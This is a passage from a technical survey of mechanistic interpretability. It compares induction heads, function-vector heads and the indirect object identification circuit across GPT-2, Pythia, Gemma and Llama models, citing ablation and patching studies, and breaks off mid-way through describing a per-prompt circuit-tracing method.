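Researchers call this pointer arithmetic because the head uses a position as a pointer and adds one to it. GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, which suits this method well. On a repeated random sequence, the two constructions can produce the same attention pattern.

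### What RoPE leaves possible

Q-composition needs position vectors in the residual stream. The duplicate-token head has to copy p₅, the position vector of the earlier A, and the induction head's key has to contain p₆, the position vector of the next token. GPT-2 makes both available by adding position vectors to the input. In Llama, a duplicate-token head can still find the earlier A, but RoPE rotates only queries and keys, so the value that the head moves contains no record of where A was. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a forum walkthrough, makes the same argument about an older scheme that adds position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys. The argument applies at least as strongly to RoPE, which has no position vectors.

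K-composition still works with rotary embeddings. If token A is at position 5, a previous-token head at position 6 can attend to it using distance alone, and copies A's identity to position 6 through the value vector, which isn't rotated. The induction head then has to match a later A to that copied identity over any distance. It can do this with the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly or, in Pythia, with the dimensions that don't rotate.

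*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) provides causal evidence for this from retrieval heads, a related type of head that copies a requested fact from far back in the context, such as a random passcode hidden in a long text. Bayram found them in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 rotary dimensions in these heads cut recall from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Bayram doesn't claim that retrieval heads are induction heads, but both have to match content over long distances, so induction heads probably depend on slow rotation as well.

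RoPE doesn't strictly rule out Q-composition, because a model can work out positions without being given them. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) cites a theorem that a single transformer block can recover absolute positions without any position encoding, provided that the sequence begins with a special start token. It also constructs a three-layer transformer that performs induction without position encoding. A model could feed recovered positions into either construction. Llama 2's residual stream does contain some position information, though far less than GPT-2's. *Induction heads—illustrated* says its author knew of no evidence that trained models use such information for induction.

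The evidence that trained rotary models form induction heads through K-composition is indirect. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found both previous-token heads and induction heads in Pythia 1B and in OLMo 1B, which has Llama-style layers. K-composition needs a previous-token head, whereas Q-composition doesn't. But a model may have previous-token heads for other reasons, so finding both types doesn't show that the induction heads read from the previous-token heads.

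Attention patterns don't settle the question either. Ji-An and colleagues found that the strongest induction head in GPT-2 small, 5.1, also gives raised scores to tokens near its target. Q-composition would naturally produce this because neighbouring positions have similar vectors, but K-composition produces the same effect if the previous-token head is imprecise and tags several tokens with A. A head in the rotary model Qwen2.5-1.5B also attends to its target's neighbours.

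A clean test of K-composition would use path patching to replace the previous-token heads' contribution to the induction heads' keys and, separately, the duplicate-token heads' contribution to the induction heads' queries. Wang and colleagues did the first replacement in GPT-2 small. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison for Llama, Gemma or Pythia, so K-composition is likely but not established in these models.

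### Where the heads appear

Induction heads stand out in the rotary models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that head 15.0 in Gemma-2-2B has an induction score of 0.94, the highest of the model's 208 heads. On ordinary text this head does little, ranking 203rd on the paper's measure of departure from average behaviour. GPT-2's induction heads also do little until text repeats. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more on a similar test, with some as high as 0.98.

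The heads also form at about the same stage of training. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, none of them Llama or Gemma, and saw the heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In Pythia, induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Xu found that the induction and previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and a related mixture-of-experts model all formed within the first 2.1% of training.

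Xu also tested whether the induction heads matter by zeroing them and comparing the result with zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers. In every model tested, from 51 million to one billion active parameters, a group of three to six heads was necessary for the task. The evidence is weaker for the billion-parameter models, which rarely solved the task even when intact. Each of the 2,000 test sequences was 256 tokens long and contained the pair A B only once, surrounded by filler, before A returned at the end. Pythia 1B got 4.05% right and OLMo 1B got 1.00%. Xu also trained the smallest model, which had the GPT-2 design, six times from different random starting points on a task of retrieving a code word. All six runs learned the task, but with different heads. Heads in different models therefore have to be matched by what they do rather than by layer and number.

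These tests depend on finding individual heads. In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) looked for induction in the whole residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2. Each model was given 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. Luick shrank one token's input vector by a few percent and measured how much this changed the vectors at all later positions in each layer.

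A model that only registers a repeated token should show the largest change 64 positions later, at the second copy. A model doing induction should show it 63 positions later, at the token just before the second copy, where the model is about to predict that copy. In all three models, the peak starts at 64 and moves to 63 in deeper layers. In Gemma-2-2B, it moves mainly in layers 15 to 20 of 26, and head 15.0 is at the start of that range. In GPT-2-XL, it moves smoothly from about layer 15 to layer 30 of 48. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moves back and forth several times in the early layers before settling at 63.

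The shape of the response hardly depended on the strength of the perturbation, so the shift is unlikely to be an artefact of one setting. In Gemma-2-2B, attention layers and MLPs contributed about equally to the signal at the end of the model. The MLPs may not be performing induction, though, since an MLP that only amplifies what a head has copied would also contribute. The method shows that the behaviour builds up across the middle and later layers of all three models, but not which heads compose with which.

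Induction heads in at least one rotary model also do more than the simple construction allows. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the same line of Shakespeare seven times and examined the induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mainly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 paid almost no attention to it. They then mixed three scrambled versions of the line, so that each token's successor differed between versions, and most of the heads came to attend more to successors from the matching version.

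A tag that records only the previous token can't support this, because that token is the same in all three versions, so the keys must contain something about the tokens before that one. Nothing suggests that the difference comes from RoPE, since even in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Copying tokens and copying words

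The standard test for induction heads uses random tokens so that a model can't predict the text from what it learned in training, but this also leaves out whole words that span several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that different heads copy single tokens and whole words in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

A head's concept copying score measures whether it carries more than the next token when the model copies text. The test uses words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". Each head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w", is patched into a prompt whose first half is different and gives the model nothing to copy. If the patch makes "ax" more likely after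 "w", the head must have carried more than the next token, because the next token was only "w". The score is the average increase in probability over 1,024 names and phrases. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the increase for the very next token.

The two scores picked out largely different heads, and attention patterns confirmed the distinction. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where earlier work found that models tend to store a whole word's meaning.

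Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads on each ranking, replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary documents. The test prompts listed ten words, followed by a second list that gave each word's translation, synonym or antonym, or simply repeated it. In Llama-2-7b the results were:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
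| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Mostly intact | Drops sharply |

The model can still copy English words when either its token heads or its concept heads are ablated, because it can copy them by token or by meaning. With the top 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results to Llama-2-7b in the list tasks. In all four models, ablating concept heads did the most damage to tasks that depend on meaning, but the effects of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The separation between the two kinds of heads was weaker for single-token words, so token heads may help with meaning when a word doesn't have to be reassembled from several tokens.

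The concept heads seem to carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on language. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' outputs from a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching worked best when they used about 80 heads.

Concept heads may have gone unnoticed in GPT-2 because the tests used on it could not reveal them. A repeated string of random tokens contains no words, so a head that looks for the ends of words has nothing to attend to. Head 13.23 in Llama-2-7b, a strong concept head, scored only about 0.20 on the standard attention test. Researchers studying IOI also used only one-token names. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models translate and match similar words, but they expected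 the same heads to copy verbatim too. Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between concept heads and the heads that copy verbatim.

It is unknown whether GPT-2 has concept heads, because Feucht and colleagues didn't test it. Pythia-6.9b has them despite its GPT-2-style MLPs and LayerNorm, so gated MLPs and RMSNorm aren't necessary. All four models tested use RoPE and are far larger than GPT-2 small, so GPT-2 small might lack concept heads because of its position encoding or its size. Size seems the more likely reason, as nothing in the mechanism obviously requires rotary positions. Running the same test on GPT-2-XL would help separate the two.

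### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues' broader claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning relies on one measure, which compares a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Many other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A head could matter a lot for one kind of in-context learning and little for the other.

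Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot learning in Llama-3-8B and in InternLM2-20B, which is based on the Llama design. They ranked heads by how strongly each one attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, using 50 random tokens repeated four times. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) with average outputs. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

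The tasks used arbitrary labels so that the models would have to learn from the examples. In the repetition task, a model labels four letters "Foo" if they follow the pattern X H X H and "Bar" if they don't. In the word-pair tasks, it must learn, for example, that a fruit followed by an animal gets one label and a piece of furniture followed by a profession gets another. The table gives accuracy in percent, with chance at 50% for two labels and 25% for four.

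| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
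| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Induction heads also mattered for ordinary language tasks. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, ablating the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of the accuracy gained from ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment test, the ablation removed more than the whole gain, leaving accuracy below the level with no examples. But on hate speech detection, induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

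To check that the induction pattern itself was responsible, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking the top 3% of heads this way reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on four-label word pairs to 45.2%, close to the 40.8% from full ablation. InternLM2-20B's accuracy on repetition was lower with blocking (61.2%) than with ablation (72.5%). A blocked head still writes to the residual stream, and information from the wrong tokens may do more harm than the average output used in ablation.

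Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that such ablations attribute to induction heads an effect that comes from a different type of head. Function-vector (FV) heads write a compact representation of the task, such as "give the antonym". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, inserted the average into a prompt whose example answers had been shuffled, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The shuffled examples no longer show the task, so a head with a large effect must be supplying it.

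"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" compares the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector (FV) score in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The scores were still correlated, since a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Ablating heads with high induction scores will therefore also remove some FV heads, which carry task information.

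Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function vector (FV) heads on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as in Llama-3-8B, but less than removing FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations, sparing the top FV heads when removing induction heads and the top induction heads when removing FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads was about as harmless as removing random heads, while removing the remaining FV heads still hurt accuracy badly. In Pythia 70M, the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

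The results were different on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to define in-context learning. Induction heads help a model predict long texts, which often repeat themselves, but that doesn't mean they are how it learns a new task from ten examples.

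Crosbie and Shutova's results are compatible with this account, because their ablations didn't spare FV heads. Their blocking experiment doesn't rule it out either. In the letter tasks they blocked attention to labels, line breaks and colons, which would deprive an FV head of any information it collects from the labels. Their tasks also favour induction more than most, since matching a new item to an earlier one with the same pattern and copying its label is a good strategy. Repeating the Llama-3-8B ablations with the FV heads spared would show how much of the damage comes from losing induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova caution that their scores identify induction heads only by behaviour, and that grouped-query attention may change how the heads form.

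A change in architecture doesn't explain why the broad claim failed, because Yin and Steinhardt found FV heads more important than induction heads in GPT-2 as well as in Pythia and Llama 2. The gap grew with model size. The evidence is weakest for Llama 2, where individual heads had very low FV scores, possibly because of the model's design. Even so, adding the combined output of its top FV heads to a prompt with shuffled answers restored most of its accuracy. This failed only in Pythia 2.8B.

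Induction heads may still play a part in how FV heads develop. In Pythia, FV heads appear at around step 16,000, long after induction heads, and many of them had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They suspect that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more useful FV mechanism, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar progression in OLMo-2-7b, where some concept heads began as token heads, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

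Concept heads and FV heads also overlap. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the strongest concept head was also the strongest FV head by a wide margin. As groups, however, the two types have different effects. Patching FV heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made Llama-2-7b give the German word's meaning in English, while patching concept heads changed the meaning but not the output language. On the project's website, Feucht and colleagues suggest that this explains Yin and Steinhardt's result, because few-shot tasks rarely require the exact copying that token heads provide.

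## The indirect object identification circuit in Pythia

Pythia models complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using largely the same steps as GPT-2 small. The heads that produce the answer closely match those in GPT-2 small, while the heads that first detect the repeated name match less closely.

### The GPT-2 circuit head by head

The table lists the seven classes of heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, which is John in this example.

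| Class | Heads in GPT-2 small | Active at | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | Record that John came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "and", the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from John |
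| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Take over if the name movers fail |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of cases in which that name is among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

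The circuit finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, so repeating the correct name, Mary, as well should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last clause, GPT-2 small scored John above Mary 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Mentioning John a third time there instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%.

The GPT-2 small circuit is itself incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the circuit's logit difference and the full model's were 3.09 apart, while the intact model's logit difference was 3.56. GPT-2 small must therefore have other ways of doing the task, so even a perfect match with this circuit would not guarantee a complete account of how Pythia does it.

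### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads pass two kinds of information to the name movers. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so the name movers avoid John wherever it appears. The position signal identifies where John first appeared, so they avoid that position whatever name is there.

Wang and colleagues separated the two by running the model on altered sentences, saving the S-inhibition heads' outputs and inserting them into the run on the original sentence. Replacing the names with random ones in the same order keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the first two names, to give "When Mary and John", inverts the position signal and keeps the token signal. Making Mary the giver inverts both. Let p be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let t be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, irrelevant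 or inverted token signal. The results then fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

The table gives the measured logit differences, with the formula's values in brackets.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 (3.30) | −0.99 (−1.32) |
| Irrelevant | 2.45 (2.31) | −1.96 (−2.31) |
| Inverted | 1.77 (1.32) | −3.16 (−3.30) |

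In GPT-2 small, the position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. If only the position signal is wrong, the model ranks John above the correct name, even though the token signal still marks John as the name to avoid.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads presumably read the name itself from the second "John", where they attend. Adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two Johns rather than an absolute position.

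Wang and colleagues also checked whether the induction heads use pointer arithmetic. They patched the heads that feed the induction heads' queries at the second "John" and found no significant effect. The induction heads in this circuit therefore seem to rely on K-composition, which RoPE also allows.

The position signal is harder to carry over to Pythia, which has no position vectors for a head to copy. A Pythia model could still pass the same test, because swapping John and Mary also changes which name follows "When" and which follows "and". A head that passed on information about neighbouring words would therefore look as if it were sending a position signal.

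### GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) published the first replication in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, where Wang and colleagues' own brief look had been inconclusive, and found that the model reuses much of it to name the colour of an object in a list. GPT-2 medium has the same design and tokenizer as GPT-2 small, so this result shows that the circuit survives an increase in size but doesn't test whether it survives a change in architecture.

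### How the Pythia circuits were found

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed IOI and three other tasks through the training of the Pythia models. They measured task performance in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters because of the compute required.

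Path patching every connection at 154 checkpoints per model would have been too slow, so they used an approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge is a connection from one head or MLP to a later one. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one. For IOI, the corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, so that the right answer becomes John.
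2. For each edge, take the difference between the sending component's outputs in the two runs.
3. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the receiving component's input. The gradient is an average over several points between the two prompts, because at a single point it can be close to zero even for an important edge.
4. Rank the edges by the absolute size of the result.

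For an edge from u to v, with outputs a, logit difference M and m points xₖ between the prompts, the score is

score(u → v) = (aᵤ(corrupted) − aᵤ(normal)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(xₖ)

Tigges and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance when every other edge carried its corrupted value. They limited the search to 5% of the model's edges. For IOI they used 70 prompts from Wang and colleagues' generator, because 70 fitted into memory and larger sets did not give significantly better results.

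The approximation works well on GPT-2 small, where researchers can check it against the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Patching* that the ten heads EAP-IG ranks highest for IOI in that model all belong to this circuit. Researchers can't do the same check for Pythia, because no one had traced its circuit by hand beforehand.

The 80% threshold cannot be compared directly with the GPT-2 circuit's 87%. The averages Wang and colleagues used only removed information about the answer, whereas the corrupted prompts in Pythia push the model towards the wrong answer, which probably makes the test stricter. Tigges and colleagues say they cannot be sure their circuits are complete.

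### Three steps and their scores

Pythia-70M never learned the task. The other models all reached about the same final performance. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned at about the speed of Pythia-160M. Name-mover heads appeared in all the circuits after roughly 2 to 8 billion training tokens, during or just before the improvement in performance.

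Tigges and colleagues used path patching, as Wang and colleagues had, to work backwards from the logits of the fully trained Pythia-160M. Name movers and copy-suppression heads act directly on the logits. S-inhibition heads, which depend on induction heads, steer the attention of the name movers but not that of the copy-suppression heads. In Pythia-160M, the copy-suppression heads help the model by lowering the score of John, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the score of Mary.

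To find out whether other checkpoints and sizes use the same algorithm, they gave each step a score:

score = total absolute effect of the identified heads ÷ total absolute effect of all heads that could influence that step

Suppose that patching the S-inhibition heads' route into the name movers changes the logit difference by a total of 1.2, and patching all other heads along the same route changes it by 0.8. The score for that step is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8), or 60%.

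| Step | Identified heads | Effect measured on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the answer | Name movers, copy-suppression heads | Logits | Above 70% |
| Steering attention | S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Generally above 50% |
| Detecting the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

Tigges and colleagues calculated these scores for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after its circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The scores stayed level throughout.

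A high score means that known types of heads account for most of the influence that attention heads have on that step. They may not account for the same share of the model's logit difference, because the denominator excludes MLPs and heads that hurt performance add to the total just as heads that help do. When the score is just above 50%, heads that fit none of the known types account for almost half of the influence.

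### Heads change while the algorithm stays

The steps persist through training, but the heads that carry them out change. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over, and performance stayed steady. Head 5.9, the strongest successor head in Pythia-160M, also lost its behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it.

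Tigges and colleagues suspect that this is related to self-repair, the tendency of other heads to compensate when one fails, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. They did not test this explanation.

They also compared whole circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits grew more like the final one as training went on, though individual components kept moving in and out. Larger models had more stable circuits, and the circuits of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M fluctuated most. Larger models also had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average number of components in the IOI circuit. The extra heads mostly duplicate existing roles rather than taking on more specialized ones.

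A list of head numbers is valid for only one checkpoint of one model, because roles can move between heads during training and can differ between training runs.

### The heads in Pythia-160M

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) count 14 heads in seven groups in the final Pythia-160M circuit. They count 18 heads in six groups for GPT-2 small, which is the number left without the eight backup name movers. The table shows which GPT-2 roles reappear in Pythia-160M.

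| Role | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.6, though the label is in doubt |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | None |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Present |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Present |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Present; 4.6 only early in training |
| Heads that lower a name's score | 10.7, 11.10, which lower the right name | Present, but they lower the wrong name |

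The clearest difference in the algorithm is that Pythia-160M's circuit lacks duplicate-token heads. RoPE doesn't seem to explain this, because the larger Pythia models also use it and their IOI circuits do have duplicate-token heads. A simpler explanation is that induction heads and duplicate-token heads supply much the same information, as they do in GPT-2 small, so a small model may need only one of the two.

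Haklay and colleagues question the role of head 2.6. Their automated research agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, runs experiments on one head at a time and proposes a description of its role. The agent did not consistently find a previous-token pattern in 2.6. In a larger check on 150 texts from the Pile, Pythia's training data, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The head may still attend to the previous token in IOI sentences, which is what matters for this circuit. But its previous-token label is weaker than the labels for GPT-2's 2.2 and 4.11, which have the highest previous-token scores in that model on random tokens. The three scores would not reveal a problem here, because they stop at the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads and do not measure what feeds the induction heads.

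Haklay and colleagues also tested the role labels without relying on human descriptions. They reasoned that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. For each pair of heads, they swapped the QK weights and the OV weights separately and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed on 40 prompts. They calculated a silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is positive if heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

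| Grouping of heads | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Groups from the original papers | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Random groups of similar sizes | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Agent's groups, average over runs | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Agent's groups, best run | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The published groups in Pythia-160M are much better than random, so the roles reflect something real. However, the groups fit the heads less tightly than in GPT-2 small, and the agent's best grouping beat the published one. In GPT-2 small, the agent's groupings that agreed more with the published roles were also more coherent, but this was not true in Pythia-160M.

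### Shared heads in different layers

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on twelve tasks, using a different method that doesn't need corrupted prompts. For each task they wrote 100 example sentences with five paraphrases each, and calculated the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. They averaged over the paraphrases to remove some of the effect of wording. They then applied a singular value decomposition separately to the heads and the MLP of each layer, to find the few directions in weight space that the 100 gradients share. A head scores highly if it accounts for a large part of those directions and the gradients in its layer point the same way.

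Heads count as shared if they scored highly with similar directions across many tasks. To test them causally, Zhang and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the directions of a set of heads and measured the change in logit difference.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Shared heads | 0.1, 0.9, 1.6, 1.7, 1.10, 1.11, 2.1, 2.7, 2.9 | 7.11, 9.0, 9.3, 9.5, 9.9, 10.1, 10.5, 10.7, 10.9 |
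| Their effect on IOI | +0.86 | −0.15 |
| IOI-specific heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.3, 8.6, 9.6, 9.9, 10.2 | Two heads, including 11.8 |
| Their effect on IOI | +0.67 | −0.05 |

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have twelve layers of twelve heads, but the shared heads are in the first three layers of GPT-2 small and almost all in layers 9 and 10 of Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 small, the shared heads raised the logit difference on all twelve tasks. Six of that model's seven IOI-specific heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand.

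The evidence for Pythia is much weaker. The shared heads had a sizeable positive effect on only two tasks, both about gender, and a random set of 22 components did better on both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Pythia's design and training data may move shared computation to later layers, but they also suggest that its gradients are noisier, which makes the method less reliable there.

The second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference. The analysis assigned no role to any head in layers 0 to 4 of Pythia-160M, yet the IOI circuit includes head 2.6. Even in GPT-2 small, the method was poor at identifying the induction and duplicate-token heads, which detect the repeated name early on. Pythia-160M may still have a compact circuit despite the failure of the IOI-specific heads. When Zhang and colleagues patched heads in order of their ranking, patching 10 to 30 of the 144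 heads damaged IOI nearly as much as patching all of them.

The comparison covers heads that many tasks use, and the same steps can run in different layers, so the comparison doesn't contradict the agreement between the two IOI circuits.

### How far the result generalizes

Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits from small models can be informative about larger ones. The evidence supports this within Pythia, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But the Pythia models share their design and training data, so the study can't show whether transformers generally learn the same algorithm or this training setup produces it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that models may learn tasks in order of how often they come up in the training data. In that case, shared data would explain why models of different sizes learned IOI at similar times.

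The agreement between Pythia and GPT-2 small is better evidence that the circuit is general than the agreement among Pythia models, because Pythia differs from GPT-2 in position encoding, embeddings, block order, tokenizer and training data. Despite these differences, the main steps of the circuit are the same, and both models learn to copy the name that they have not marked as repeated.

Tigges and colleagues' method of assigning roles to heads may make Pythia's circuit look more like GPT-2's than it is. Their tests for name movers, induction heads and copy-suppression heads all come from earlier work, most of it on GPT-2. A head needed a copy score of only 10% to count as a name mover in Pythia, whereas GPT-2's name movers scored above 95%. Heads also had to affect the logit difference, which excluded many of them, but the label "name mover" still covers a wider range of behaviour in Pythia.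 Induction and duplicate-token heads needed only an above-average score, after which Tigges and colleagues inspected their attention patterns.

These tests can detect only the types of heads that researchers already know. If Pythia used an additional mechanism to steer the name movers, it would show up only as a score below 100%, and the scores for the two earlier steps are low enough to allow for one. The S-inhibition test counts a head only if it carries a position signal, so it would miss a head that relied only on the token signal. Such a head is quite plausible because Pythia lacks position vectors. An average over 70 prompts can also hide circuits that differ between prompts.

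IOI is an easy task with few plausible solutions, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks might show more variety. Pythia also keeps GPT-2's ordinary MLPs, LayerNorm and separate keys and values for each head, so its IOI circuit can't show whether the algorithm survives Llama's and Gemma's changes to those parts.

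## The indirect object identification circuit in Gemma and Llama

Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B answer IOI prompts correctly almost every time, but how they do it is less clear than in Pythia. Of two 2026 studies, one traces Gemma's circuit a prompt at a time, and the other tests whether the parts of Gemma and Llama that matter for IOI are specific to that task. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads in GPT-2 small into types such as name movers and S-inhibition heads, but neither study does this for Gemma or Llama.

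### Tracing one prompt at a time

Researchers found the IOI circuits of GPT-2 small and Pythia by comparing normal prompts with altered ones and averaging over many sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead build a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. Their method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), looks for why a head attends where it does.

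ACC++ starts from the singular value decomposition of the head's QK matrix, which turns the attention score into a sum of simple terms. Each term has a strength σₖ and a pair of directions, uₖ for the attending token and vₖ for the attended one:

score(i, j) = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Suppose that a late head attends from "to" to "Mary". The method then works as follows:

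1. Split the residual stream at "to" into the outputs of the embedding and of every earlier head and MLP.
2. Project each output onto each direction uₖ. Every pairing of a component with a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in GPT-2 small's tenth layer, that makes more than 7,500 candidates.
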